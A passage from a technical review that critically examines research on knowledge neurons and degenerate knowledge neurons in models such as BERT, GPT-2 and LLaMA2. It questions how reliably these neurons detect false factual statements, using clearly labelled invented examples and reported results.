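Suppose a model gives "Dodoma" a probability of 80%, and the search has located four knowledge neurons. T_low is 5 percentage points and T_high is 30. The first step gives these invented results:

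| Neuron suppressed | Probability of "Dodoma" | Drop in points | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 35 | No |
| 2 | 78% | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 77% | 3 | Yes |
| 4 | 79% | 1 | Yes |

The second step tests the three pairs that remain:

| Pair suppressed | Probability of "Dodoma" | Drop in points | Degenerate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 35% | 45 | Yes |
| 2 and 4 | 76% | 4 | No |
| 3 and 4 | 75% | 5 | No |

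The algorithm returns the pair of neurons 2 and 3. Its first step excludes neuron 1, the most important single neuron, because nothing can replace it. The algorithm also misses larger groups. If three neurons could all replace one another, suppressing any two would leave the third to preserve the answer, so no pair would pass.

### Other explanations for a degenerate pair

Two neurons can meet both conditions without either acting as a backup. Suppose "Dodoma" has only one competitor and leads it by 6 points in the model's scores before they are converted to probabilities, and two neurons each contribute 3 of those points. With both neurons active, the probability of "Dodoma" is 1 / (1 + exp(−6)), or 99.8%. Suppressing one cuts the lead to 3 and the probability to 95.3%, a drop of only 4.5 percentage points. Suppressing both eliminates the lead and cuts the probability to 50%.

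These neurons count as a degenerate pair under the example's thresholds, even though their effects on the scores add up and neither changes its behaviour when the other is off. This happens because probabilities flatten near 100%. To find real backups, one would have to check whether the neurons' effects on the scores also fail to add up, or whether one neuron becomes more active when the other is off.

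Chen and colleagues also found degenerate pairs in the English models BERT and GPT-2, so the pairs do not require multilingual training. This rules out the possibility that these apparent backups exist only because a multilingual model stores a fact once for each language.

### Degeneracy and redundancy

Chen and colleagues took the word "degenerate" from biology, where it describes parts whose functions overlap only partly, rather than defective parts. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, distinguishes such parts from redundant ones, which are identical and do the same job, like the many pacemaker cells that can each generate a heartbeat. *Networked buffering* adds that degenerate parts respond in the same way under some conditions but not others.

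In a language model, this would mean that two neurons both support "Dodoma" as the capital of Tanzania, while one also supports a fact about Peru and the other a fact about chemistry. Deleting either neuron would leave the model's knowledge of Tanzania's capital intact but could damage the other fact that neuron supports. If the neurons were merely redundant, one of them could be deleted without damaging any fact.

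The algorithm does not test this distinction. Both conditions concern a single query, so a pair of identical neurons would meet them as easily as two with different additional functions. To show degeneracy in the biological sense, researchers would have to suppress each neuron separately and find different effects on other facts.

Chen and colleagues expected these neurons to help detect false statements because the overlap should make a model's knowledge of a fact more stable and less prone to error. But stability under suppression doesn't show that the neurons respond differently to true and false statements, and neither condition compares a neuron's activation for "Dodoma" with its activation for "Dar es Salaam". Averaging activations also fits poorly with the idea that one active neuron is enough. A true statement that produces activations of 2 and 0 in a pair of neurons would have the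 same average as a false statement that produces an activation of 1 in both.

### Groups of any size

In *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024), Chen and colleagues revised their definition of degenerate knowledge neurons, arguing that a fact may need more than two neurons and that their first method ignored the connections between neurons. They looked for several groups of neurons that can each express the fact alone. The answer's probability should stay about the same if any one group is active and fall sharply if all are suppressed.

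Their new method, neurological topology clustering, begins with the knowledge neurons that AMIG finds. It defines the distance between two neurons in adjacent layers as 1/|w|, where w is the weight of their connection, so a strong connection means a short distance. For neurons in layers further apart, it adds up the distances along the shortest path through other knowledge neurons. It treats neurons in the same layer as infinitely far apart, because information does not pass directly between them.

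The method then forms clusters by raising a distance limit from zero and joining neurons within it. Suppose neurons a and b are 1 unit apart, b and c are 2 apart, and b and d are 6 apart, with no shorter routes. At a limit of 1, a and b join. Neuron c joins them at 2, and d joins at 6. The cluster {a, b} therefore lasts for 1 unit, while {a, b, c} lasts for 4. In persistent homology, a branch of mathematics that studies which features of a shape last across different scales, the longer-lived cluster is considered more significant.

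Chen and colleagues keep clusters that last more than half as long as the most persistent one. They then keep only those that give the correct answer a probability of at least 0.3 when active.

The distance measure is crude. It ignores whether a weight is positive or negative, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge in the final version of the paper, so a neuron that strongly inhibits another counts as its close neighbour. It also leaves out all neurons that AMIG did not select, even if they carry information between two that it did select.

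### Results on GPT-2 and LLaMA2

Chen and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7b with TempLAMA, a dataset of dated facts such as which team an athlete played for in a given year. They compared it with their earlier pairs and with general-purpose clustering methods, including K-means and DBSCAN. For each fact, they suppressed some of the groups and then all of them. A good method produces a small drop when some groups are suppressed and a large drop when all are. The table gives the average drops for GPT-2.

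| Method | Some groups suppressed | All groups suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 9.3% | 55.6% |
| K-means | 34.4% | 38.9% |
| DBSCAN | 23.9% | 34.7% |
| Earlier pairs | −0.8% | 0.9% |

The minus sign means that the probability rose slightly. In LLaMA2, the pairs did little better: suppressing one neuron raised the probability by 1.0%, and suppressing both lowered it by 2.0%.

The new groups fit the definition much better on average, but the results vary widely. In GPT-2, suppressing all of a fact's groups cut the probability by 92% for facts with four groups but by 1.3% for facts with eight. In LLaMA2, the new method had no advantage for facts with two groups, where the drops were 2.8% and 15.6%, compared with 2.8% and 16.1% for K-means.

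The comparison between 55.6% and 0.9% is also not entirely fair, because the new groups can contain any number of neurons while a pair contains two, and switching off more neurons usually does more damage. The comparison with K-means and DBSCAN is more informative because they also form groups of different sizes.

Chen and colleagues define the drop as the loss in probability divided by the original probability, which can't exceed 100%. But their full results for the comparison methods include drops of 118.1% and 125.6%, and they exclude only facts with values above 900. Some of the numbers must therefore come from a calculation other than the one they state. None of the new method's averages for GPT-2 exceeds 100%, but the same problem could affect results for individual facts within those averages.

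### The published version

Neither 55.6% nor 0.9% appears in the version that Chen and colleagues published at the ACL conference in 2025. It replaces them with a "generalized curvature ratio", which measures how abruptly the probability falls when the last group goes:

ratio = |drop with all groups suppressed − mean drop with some suppressed| / standard deviation of the drops with some suppressed

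In GPT-2, the average ratio is 26.82 for the new method and 1.68 for the pairs. In LLaMA2, it is 11.63 and 2.98.

These averages mix two units. When a fact has only two groups, there is just one partial drop and so no standard deviation to divide by, and Chen and colleagues use the plain difference in percentage points instead. All the scores for the pairs are plain differences, so they are directly comparable only with the new method's scores on facts with two groups, which are 45.10 in GPT-2 and 12.80 in LLaMA2.

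These differences agree with the earlier version, so the final paper presents the same results for two groups in another form. For GPT-2, the full 2024 table gives drops of −0.79% and 0.89% for the pairs, a difference of 1.68 points. The new method's drops for two groups are 7.9% and 53%, a difference of 45.1 points.

With three or more groups, the new ratio can be higher for a small total drop than for a large one. Partial drops of 1% and 1.2% have a mean of 1.1% and a standard deviation of 0.1%, so a total drop of 6.1% gives a ratio of 50. Partial drops of 0% and 20% have a mean and standard deviation of 10%, so a total drop of 90% gives a ratio of 8. The 2024 percentages have faults, but they are easier to interpret.

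The final paper adds significance tests, with p-values below 0.00001 for every comparison between the new method and the others. The tests treat 34,963 entries as separate facts, but TempLAMA contains only 4,050 distinct facts, many of them repeated for several years. The p-values therefore overstate how certain the results are, although in GPT-2 the gap between the new groups and the pairs is too large for this to matter much. On French facts from mLAMA, tested only in LLaMA2, the new method averaged a ratio of 11.38, compared with 5.30 for K-means.

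In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the models on a set of facts, then damaged the queries by replacing, adding or deleting a word. With the new groups suppressed, the models gave the correct answer a probability roughly 30% to 50% lower on damaged queries than on intact ones. Suppressing random neurons, or other knowledge neurons, had less effect. This is better evidence that the groups matter to the models' answers, because each comparison suppressed the same number of neurons.

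### What the weak pairs mean for the first detector

Chen and colleagues built their first detector on pairs from the earlier method. By definition, the model needs at least one neuron of each pair to produce the right answer. But a 0.9% cut would lower a 60% probability only to about 59.5%, so GPT-2 hardly needed either neuron.

Every pair had to lower the probability by more than T_high to qualify, so the average drop must be larger than T_high. T_high must therefore have been below one percentage point, unless the 2024 comparison applied the algorithm differently. With a threshold that low, the second condition excludes very little, and many of the pairs could be neurons with almost no influence on the fact.

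The detector could still work, because a neuron can be more active for true statements without affecting the model's answers. But in that case the argument from backups would give no reason to expect these neurons to be better than others, and only a comparison with other neurons could show that they are. The weak result also covers only GPT-2 and LLaMA2. Chen and colleagues used the detector on m-BERT, m-GPT and BERT as well, but did not report how much suppressing the pairs lowered the answer's probability in those models.

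## Whether the neurons respond to facts or to wording

People can word the same fact in many ways, so a detector needs neurons that respond to the fact and not just to one phrasing of it. If a neuron is active for "The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma" but inactive for "Tanzania has its capital in Dodoma", it is responding to the phrasing, and a detector built on it would fail when the wording changed.

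### Activity on text from the web

Dai and colleagues tested their knowledge neurons on text they had not used to find them. For each fact, they used the Bing search engine to collect up to ten texts containing both the subject and the object, such as "Ireland" and "Dublin", and up to ten chosen only for containing the subject. They hid the object in the first group and a random word in the second. They also used random texts for comparison. The table shows the average activation of each fact's knowledge neurons, and of neurons chosen by activation alone.

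| Text contains | Number of texts | Knowledge neurons | Neurons chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object | 210,217 | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Subject only | 266,020 | 0.019 | 2.312 |
| Random text | not stated | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The knowledge neurons were hardly more active for text that mentioned Ireland but not Dublin than for random text, so they do not simply respond to the subject's name. However, BERT had to predict the hidden word "Dublin" in the texts with both names, and a random hidden word, possibly a common one like "the", in the others. Neurons that make city names more probable would produce the same pattern, even if they had no connection to capitals.

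Dai and colleagues also compare texts in which the hidden word is the same. The neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 6.36 for "Our trip in Dublin, the capital and largest city of Ireland", but −0.30 for an advertisement for the "Dublin experience". The neurons for Kuwait's continent averaged 6.63 for a sentence calling Kuwait one of the smallest countries in Asia, but −0.59 for one about a company named Noor Asia. This suggests that the neurons respond to the relation as well as to the answer. But the examples are only the highest- and lowest-activating texts for three facts, and both of the highest-activating texts about Ireland contain the phrase "the capital and largest city of Ireland", which closely resembles the original cloze query.

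The averages also do not show how well the neurons separate individual texts, because that also depends on the spread of the activations, which Dai and colleagues do not report. If activations in each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, a text with both names would have a higher activation than a text with only the subject 75% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2, this would fall to 57%.

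More importantly for a detector, the experiment included no false statements. With the object (here, the city) hidden, "Dublin is the capital of Ireland" and "Cork is the capital of Ireland" become the same input, so the neurons would have responded identically to both.

### Activity as a measure of recall

In *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the neurons to measure whether a model recalls a fact while it reasons. They wrote 4,550 questions that each require two facts, such as "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?" A model needs to know that General Motors makes the car and who chairs the company. They kept only questions for which the model could state both facts separately.

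They located the knowledge neurons for each fact by asking direct questions in more than five phrasings. They then averaged these neurons' activations while the model worked on the two-step question. Chen and colleagues' detector compares the same kind of average with a threshold. The table shows the average for direct questions and how it changed when the model answered the two-step question immediately, reasoned step by step, or reasoned step by step with worked examples to follow.

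| Model | Fact | Direct question | Immediate answer | Step by step | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | First | 2.44 | −10.8% | +11.6% | +17.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Second | 2.61 | −11.8% | −8.5% | +2.4% |
| LLaMA2-7B | First | 2.01 | −13.2% | −2.5% | +1.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Second | 1.89 | −8.2% | −8.3% | +2.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | First | 1.70 | −10.8% | +11.2% | +13.0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | Second | 1.72 | −9.0% | +6.2% | +7.3% |

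Wang and colleagues conclude that models recall facts less reliably inside a longer question and that step-by-step reasoning helps. Wording could explain part of this pattern. The direct question about General Motors' chairperson includes the company's name, but a two-step question leaves it out, and written reasoning steps can reintroduce it.

Changing the neurons gave stronger evidence. When the models answered immediately, amplifying the neurons for both facts corrected 31% to 38% of wrong answers, and suppressing them made 64% to 92% of right answers wrong. Making the same changes to an equal number of random neurons corrected 1% to 18% of wrong answers and made 4% to 26% of right answers wrong. The knowledge neurons therefore affect answers to questions worded differently from the ones used to locate them, although in LLaMA2 amplifying random neurons corrected about half as many answers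 as amplifying the knowledge neurons did.

The measure assumes, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, that the neurons for a fact stay the same in every context. They classify 28% to 44% of the correct immediate answers as shortcuts because the neurons for at least one of the facts were not active enough. If the model uses other neurons for the same fact when the question is longer, some of these answers were not shortcuts.

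In another experiment, Wang and colleagues placed a false statement before the question, such as one saying that George Eliot died in Atlanta, and then asked where the author of *Middlemarch* died. The neurons for the contradicted fact became more active than with no added statement or with an unrelated one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the conflict makes the model rely more on its stored knowledge, but the neurons may simply respond to any mention of George Eliot's death, true or false. Either way, a detector that treats high activity as a sign of truth could accept a false statement that contradicts a fact stored in the model. The experiment does not show whether a detector would make this mistake, because it measured activity during the question rather than the false statement and included no true statement for comparison.

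### The same method finds neurons for grammar

Niu and colleagues applied Dai and colleagues' search to grammar. They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". From one set of 1,000 pairs, they took 283 combinations of a determiner ("this", "that", "these" or "those") and a noun, and placed each combination in all 1,000 sentence contexts. They then searched BERT, with the same thresholds as for facts, for neurons that raised the probability of the correct determiner.

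One neuron appeared for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". Another appeared for most of the singular combinations and for no plural ones. Most of the grammar neurons were in the top layers, as were most of the fact neurons. The two groups also appeared about as consistently across prompts. The minimum share of prompts a neuron had to appear in, set so that two to five neurons remained, ranged from 62% to 78% across six grammatical tests and from 52% to 81% across six factual relations.

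Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of words that the search had not included, such as "both", "several" and "various". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which occurs more often with plural nouns but doesn't require one ("scattered rioting" is correct English). Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron responds to which words tend to appear together, and only resembles a grammatical category.

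Changing the neurons also had a limited effect on the models' answers. In four tests of determiners, suppressing the neurons lowered BERT's accuracy by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points, from at least 97%. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite 2023 results from Yao and colleagues, who edited knowledge neurons to produce a intended answer. The success rate ranged from 1.66% with GPT-J to 47.86% with T5-XL, both on the CounterFact dataset.

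They conclude from this that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", regularities in which words follow which contexts, rather than knowledge. Their tests of ROME, another editing method, which changes the weights of a middle feed-forward layer, also support this conclusion. After one edit to GPT-2 XL, its output recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After another, it gave Rome as the capital of Canada but completed "Rome is the capital of" with Italy.

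A successful search for fact neurons is poor evidence of stored facts, because the same search also finds neurons for determiners. This does not rule out neurons for facts, since a model could use the same mechanism for both grammar and facts. The low success rate of edits could mean that other neurons hold copies of the fact. The "scattered" and "tooth pain" results are harder to reconcile with the idea that neurons store facts, because in both cases the effect followed the words instead of the meaning.

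A comparison with Balogh's work on GPT-2 Small strengthens the case. Eight last-layer neurons recurred for most of his prompts, and three of them (numbers 1611, 2044 and 2910) are also among the five neurons that Niu and colleagues list for masculine pronouns in the same model. The search seems to return some of the same influential neurons whatever the target, at least in this layer. Balogh also copied the activations of the top 20 neurons from one country's capital prompt to another's. This did not transfer the capital in any of five attempts, though he considers the test too small to be strong evidence on its own.

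### A signal can be useful without being the memory

The detector could work even if much of this criticism is right. Niu and colleagues address where a model stores facts and what controls its answers, but a detector only needs activity that differs between true and false statements. For example, BERT's plural neuron appeared for every plural combination and for no singular one, so its activity may indicate grammatical number very reliably, even though suppressing it rarely changes the model's choice.

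Other research supports distinguishing between storing a fact and using it. *From Storage to Access* (2026) cites several studies in which a model's internal activity carried signs of truthfulness that were missing from its answer. So a detector might work even if nobody knows where the fact is stored.

This defence does not address the problem of wording. If a neuron responds to words that often appear together, it may be most active for the most plausible falsehoods. "Dar es Salaam" probably appears near "Tanzania" more often than "Dodoma" does, because it is the larger and better-known city.

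Even detectors trained directly on labelled examples can depend on phrasing. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), three probing methods separated true from false statements with an AUROC of at least 0.96, but their performance fell as superficial changes made the statements less like the originals, even for questions that the model answered correctly. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a more extreme case in models trained to give wrong answers. A direction in their internal activity identified dishonesty with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original wording, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded questions. Neither result concerns knowledge neurons, but both show that a detector can do well on one wording without recognising truth in general.

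### Facts whose neurons change with the phrasing

*Knowledge Localization* (Chen et al.) defines a fact's consistency score as the share of its neurons that appear for at least two phrasings. It classifies facts that score below 0.1 as inconsistent and the rest as consistent.

Suppose three phrasings give the sets {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 5, 6, 7} and {8, 9, 10, 11}. Of the 11 distinct neurons, only neuron 1 appears in more than one set, so the score is 1/11, or 0.09, and the fact counts as inconsistent. The table shows the results for AMIG alone next to the shares for all three localization methods.

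| Model | Inconsistent with AMIG | Inconsistent with all three methods | Average score of consistent facts, AMIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 47% | 42% | 0.25 |
| LLaMA2-7b | 60% | 55% | 0.20 |
| LLaMA3-8b | 82% | 77% | 0.19 |

Even for "consistent" facts, at least three-quarters of the neurons appeared for only one phrasing (last column). The exact share of inconsistent facts depends on the choice of 0.1 as the limit. A limit calculated from the data instead gave 53% for GPT-2 and 70% for both LLaMA models.

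A low score could also mean that the search picks different neurons by chance. Agreement between the three methods does not rule this out, because they all use integrated gradients. Chen and colleagues therefore located neurons with one phrasing, set the corresponding weights to zero, and tested the model on that phrasing and on others. The table gives the success rate of these erasures.

| Model | Type of fact | Phrasing used in the search | Other phrasings |
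|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Consistent | 55% | 47% |
| GPT-2 | Inconsistent | 50% | 9% |
| LLaMA2-7b | Consistent | 33% | 34% |
| LLaMA2-7b | Inconsistent | 36% | 11% |
| LLaMA3-8b | Consistent | 28% | 30% |
| LLaMA3-8b | Inconsistent | 34% | 4% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons worked about as well on the original phrasing as it did for consistent facts, but it rarely worked on other phrasings. Chance would not produce this pattern, so the neurons seem to be specific to particular phrasings. Erasing the neurons for all phrasings together raised the success rate on other phrasings to between 40% and 60%. But it also damaged the models broadly, more than doubling their perplexity on ordinary text.

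Chen and colleagues call their alternative account query localization. They propose that, for inconsistent facts, the neurons correspond to the query instead of the fact. They also propose that attention selects which neurons become active. To test this second claim, they suppressed positions with high attention scores. The activations of the query's own knowledge neurons fell clearly, while those of random neurons and of neurons found for other phrasings changed little. In this account, two phrasings of one fact can lead to the same answer through different neurons, and the neurons for one phrasing stay mostly inactive when the model reads the other.

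### Neurons that follow a name

Some neurons still respond when the wording changes. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for neurons that respond to a person, place or other entity whatever the text says about it. They gave each model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and ranked neurons by how strongly and consistently they responded at the end of the name.

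The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B. Reversing and tripling the activation of the top neuron for Barack Obama lowered the model's score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. The intervention was similarly specific for 131 of 200 entities. The same neuron ranked first for most misspellings of Obama's name, and the neuron for Paris also ranked first for the city's name in other languages. The effects were weaker in the other model families.

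Such neurons also respond partly to wording. In Yona and colleagues' list, Troy and Helen of Troy share a top neuron, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid.

A neuron for Tanzania would also be of little use for checking its capital, because the true and false statements both name Tanzania. In a model that processes text from left to right, such as Qwen, the neuron's activation at "Tanzania" cannot depend on the city that follows. A detector needs neurons that are stable across phrasings and also sensitive to the object (here, the city), and not every stable neuron is.

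### Neurons found with one template and used with another

Suppose a detector uses ten neurons located with template A, "The capital of X is Y". For a statement in this template, each neuron has an activation of 2 if the statement is true and 1 if it is false. A threshold of 1.5 therefore separates the true statements from the false ones.

Template B, "X has its capital in Y", has ten knowledge neurons of its own and shares only two with template A. Assume that the two shared neurons behave as before and that the other eight have an activation of 0.2 whether the statement is true or false. The detector then calculates these averages:

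| Statement | Template A | Template B |
|---|---|---|
| True | 2.0 | (2 × 2 + 8 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.56 |
| False | 1.0 | (2 × 1 + 8 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.36 |

With the old threshold, the detector labels every statement in template B false. No single threshold can separate true from false statements in both templates, because a false statement in template A scores higher than a true one in template B. The fact would still count as consistent under Chen and colleagues' definition, since 2 of the 18 neurons (0.11) are shared.

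A separate threshold for template B would only partly help, because the gap between the averages for true and false statements has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.2, in proportion to the share of neurons that carry over. If the averages vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5, AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.61.

A test that uses one template per relation can't show whether neurons respond to the fact or to the wording, because the search for neurons, the true statements and the false statements all use the same wording. Pooling neurons across many facts doesn't solve this problem. If all the queries contain "The capital of", the neurons they have in common may respond to those words. Selecting degenerate neurons doesn't solve it either, because Chen and colleagues' algorithm checks only how suppressing neurons affects the answer and doesn't compare phrasings.

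A more promising approach is to use several templates from the start when choosing neurons. For editing, Chen and colleagues ranked neurons by 0.7 times their average score across phrasings minus 0.3 times the standard deviation, which favours neurons with high and steady scores. For inconsistent facts, erasing the selected neurons succeeded on other phrasings in 40% of cases in GPT-2 and 30% in LLaMA3-8b, up from 9% and 4%, and perplexity rose by only about 10%. The same ranking could be used to choose neurons for a detector, but these experiments did not test whether the neurons distinguish true statements from false ones.

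## Experiments that use the neurons to detect false statements

Chen and colleagues tested their detector in two experiments. They published the first at the AAAI conference in March 2024, and in the abstract they present it as proof that degenerate knowledge neurons help language models detect wrong facts. The second appeared in a 2024 preprint. Both experiments mainly use neurons found with other facts of the same relation, because locating the neurons behind a claim requires already knowing the right answer.

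### Making false statements from true ones

The dataset mLAMA contains only true facts, so Chen and colleagues created false statements by replacing the object in each triple with another object drawn at random from the same relation. In their example, (Tanzania, capital, Dodoma) becomes (Tanzania, capital, Dar es Salaam).

Most of the false statements were probably easier to spot than this one. The other objects of the relation are mainly the capitals of other countries, so a random draw would usually give a statement like "The capital of Tanzania is Lima". A model that doesn't know Tanzania's capital could still reject that statement because Lima and Tanzania rarely occur together in text, but it could not reject Dar es Salaam for that reason. The test therefore consists mostly of obvious errors, and its scores may overstate how well the detector would handle plausible ones.

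### The procedure, with Tanzania as the example

The detector works in five steps:

1. Split the queries of each relation into two parts.
2. For each query in the first part, locate the knowledge neurons with AMIG and search them for degenerate pairs.
3. Count how often each neuron occurs in these pairs, and keep the neurons that pass a frequency threshold of t%.
4. Feed the model each query from the second part, together with its true or false object, and average the activations of the kept neurons.
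5. Judge the statement true if the average exceeds a threshold λ, and false otherwise.

Suppose the first part contains five queries about capitals, and the search returns these invented pairs:

| Country | Degenerate pairs |
|---|---|
| Ireland | (a, b), (c, d) |
| Peru | (a, b), (a, e) |
| Kenya | (a, c), (b, f) |
| Austria | (a, c) |
| Japan | (a, b) |

Neuron a occurs for all five countries, b for four and c for three, while d, e and f occur for one each. If t is 50% of the queries, the detector keeps a, b and c. Tanzania is in the second part, so it played no role in this choice. The model now reads two statements about its capital, and λ is 1.3:

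| Capital named | a | b | c | Average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodoma | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | True |
| Dar es Salaam | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.1 | False |

Chen and colleagues split the queries to keep the detector from using neurons found with the tested fact itself, which they say makes the experiment more convincing. The split does prevent this, but it does not test the detector on new wording, because both parts use the same template for each relation.

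Chen and colleagues do not report several settings, including t, λ, the proportions of the split and the numbers of true and false statements. The README file in heng840's repository names two scripts for the test, under the heading of hallucination detection, but lists no values. If they chose λ by trying several values on the test statements and keeping the best, the scores are somewhat too high.

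They also do not state which word they read the activations at. In a GPT model, reading them before the city's name would give both statements the same score. Averaging over all six words would divide any difference at the city's name by six. The detector is most likely to work if it reads the activations at the object (here, the city's name) or later.

### Results for four models

For comparison, Chen and colleagues had each model judge the statements directly, without using the neurons. They do not describe how they worded the question. The table gives precision (P), recall (R) and F1 for both methods.

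| Language | Model | Direct P | Direct R | Direct F1 | Neurons P | Neurons R | Neurons F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | m-BERT | 0.222 | 0.986 | 0.362 | 0.493 | 0.599 | 0.541 |
| English | m-GPT | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.021 | 0.311 | 0.709 | 0.433 |
| Chinese | m-BERT | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.020 | 0.87* | 0.524 | 0.654 |
| Chinese | m-GPT | 0.0002 | 1.000 | 0.0004 | 0.97* | 0.511 | 0.669 |
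| English | BERT | 0.301 | 0.983 | 0.460 | 0.504 | 0.571 | 0.535 |
| English | GPT-2 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.021 | 0.315 | 0.608 | 0.415 |

\* Calculated from the recall and F1 in the same row.

In English, about half of the statements that the detector accepted with m-BERT and BERT were false, as were more than two-thirds of those it accepted with m-GPT and GPT-2. In Chinese, nearly all the accepted statements were true, but the detector rejected almost half of the true statements.

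Chen and colleagues mainly conclude that degenerate neurons help models detect wrong facts, especially in Chinese and in auto-regressive models. F1 rose in all six cases, by between 16% for BERT and 167,150% for m-GPT in Chinese. The m-GPT increase is that large only because the direct method, used as the baseline, had an F1 of almost zero.

They also conclude that models asked directly tend to call statements true, and link this to reports of chatbots going along with false premises. The direct recall of at least 0.983 fits this explanation.

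Another conclusion is that auto-regressive models have higher recall than auto-encoding ones, perhaps because they favour coherence over accuracy. The difference in recall appears in the English results, but in Chinese both models had a direct recall of 1.000, and m-BERT's recall with the neurons was slightly higher than m-GPT's.

Chen and colleagues conclude that degenerate neurons do not depend on multilingual training. The detector's scores give this some support, since BERT's F1 was close to m-BERT's and GPT-2's was close to m-GPT's. But the detection step only reads activations and does not test whether the neurons can replace one another, so the result cannot be further proof that degenerate neurons exist, though they treat it as such.

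### The second experiment: GPT-2 and LLaMA2

In *The Da Vinci Code of Large Pre-trained Language Models*, the first preprint version of *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) again tested whether degenerate neurons can be used to detect false statements, using GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7b. They identified these neurons with the newer clustering method, which allows groups of any size.

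The preprint gives a new reason to expect the detector to work. Chen and colleagues had found that degenerate neurons help a model answer a query correctly when some of its words are damaged, and they regard a factual error as another kind of damage. The analogy is weak because coping with a damaged query requires a model to respond much as it would to an intact one, whereas detecting an error requires it to respond differently.

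The facts came from TempLAMA, which covers nine relations, including political offices, sports teams and employers. A typical query is "Tom Brady plays for ___", with a date. Chen and colleagues again split each relation's queries into two parts, one for finding neurons and one for testing. They created false statements by replacing the right answer with the answer to another query in the test part. They mention only these false statements when describing the test set, but the set must also have contained true ones, or recall would have been undefined.

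TempLAMA creates two difficulties that mLAMA does not. First, many of its facts recur in several years; Tom Brady's team, for example, has an entry for every year from 2010 to 2020. Chen and colleagues do not state whether they kept all the years of a fact in the same part. If they divided the entries at random, most of the tested facts would also have helped to select the neurons. Second, the dates are a problem for GPT-2 in particular, because OpenAI released it in 2019 and it cannot have learned facts that first became true in 2020.

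The rule for pooling the neurons is also unclear. The detector keeps neurons that occur more than τ₃ times among the queries of a relation, and the appendix sets τ₃ to 0.7 times the "total number of neurons". The example with five countries has six different neurons, so a neuron would have to occur more than 4.2 times, and only neuron a would pass. If the total counts every occurrence, it is 15, so the threshold is 10.5 and no neuron passes. Chen and colleagues may have meant 70% of the queries, which would keep neurons a and b.

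The paper also describes the final score inconsistently, as an average attribution score in the text and as an activation score in the explanation of the formula. Only an activation score matches the first experiment, and computing an attribution score would require a known answer.

Chen and colleagues compared degenerate neurons with ordinary knowledge neurons and with asking the model directly to answer "True" or "False". They chose the neurons in two ways. For "Relation", they pooled neurons from other facts, as in the Tanzania example. For "Golden", they used each tested fact's true answer to locate its neurons.

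| Choice of neurons | Method | GPT-2 P | GPT-2 R | GPT-2 F1 | LLaMA2 P | LLaMA2 R | LLaMA2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | Knowledge neurons | 0.489 | 0.511 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 | 0.468 |
| Relation | Degenerate neurons | 0.497 | 0.520 | 0.508 | 0.505 | 0.500 | 0.502 |
| Golden | Knowledge neurons | 0.600 | 0.636 | 0.618 | 0.568 | 0.741 | 0.643 |
| Golden | Degenerate neurons | 0.549 | 0.848 | 0.667 | 0.530 | 0.955 | 0.682 |
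| None | Direct question | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that degenerate neurons are the best at fact-checking. They do have the highest F1 scores, but with pooled neurons their advantage over ordinary knowledge neurons is only 0.008 in GPT-2 and 0.034 in LLaMA2, and the paper gives no margins of error. In the Golden condition, the advantage is larger and comes entirely from recall. The degenerate neurons accepted more of the true statements than ordinary knowledge neurons did, but a larger share of what they accepted was false. For LLaMA2, they accepted 95.5% of the true statements, but 47% of the statements they accepted were false.

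Chen and colleagues also conclude that models are poor at judging statements directly. They suggest that a model may answer a query correctly yet fail to recognise an error in it because it is not familiar enough with the fact. The very low scores are consistent with this, but they conflict with the first experiment. GPT-2 accepted every true statement when asked directly in that experiment, but only 1.5% of them in this one. The datasets differ, but such a large reversal suggests that the answers depended heavily on how Chen and colleagues asked the question or read the reply.

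They also say that LLaMA2 detected false statements better than GPT-2, and cite this as evidence that degeneracy increases with a model's size. But LLaMA2 did better only in the Golden condition. With pooled neurons, GPT-2's F1 was slightly higher, at 0.508 compared with 0.502.

### Why the Golden condition cannot check a claim

Applying the Golden method to "The capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam" requires giving the search the correct answer, "Dodoma". But anyone who has that answer can detect the error by comparing the two names. That comparison is almost always right, whereas the Golden detector for LLaMA2 was wrong about nearly half of the statements it accepted.

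Letting the model supply the answer does not help much. The search could use whatever the model fills in for "The capital of Tanzania is ___". If the model answered "Dodoma", comparing that answer with the claim would again show whether the claim is true, without using the neurons. If it answered "Dar es Salaam", the search would return neurons for the wrong city.

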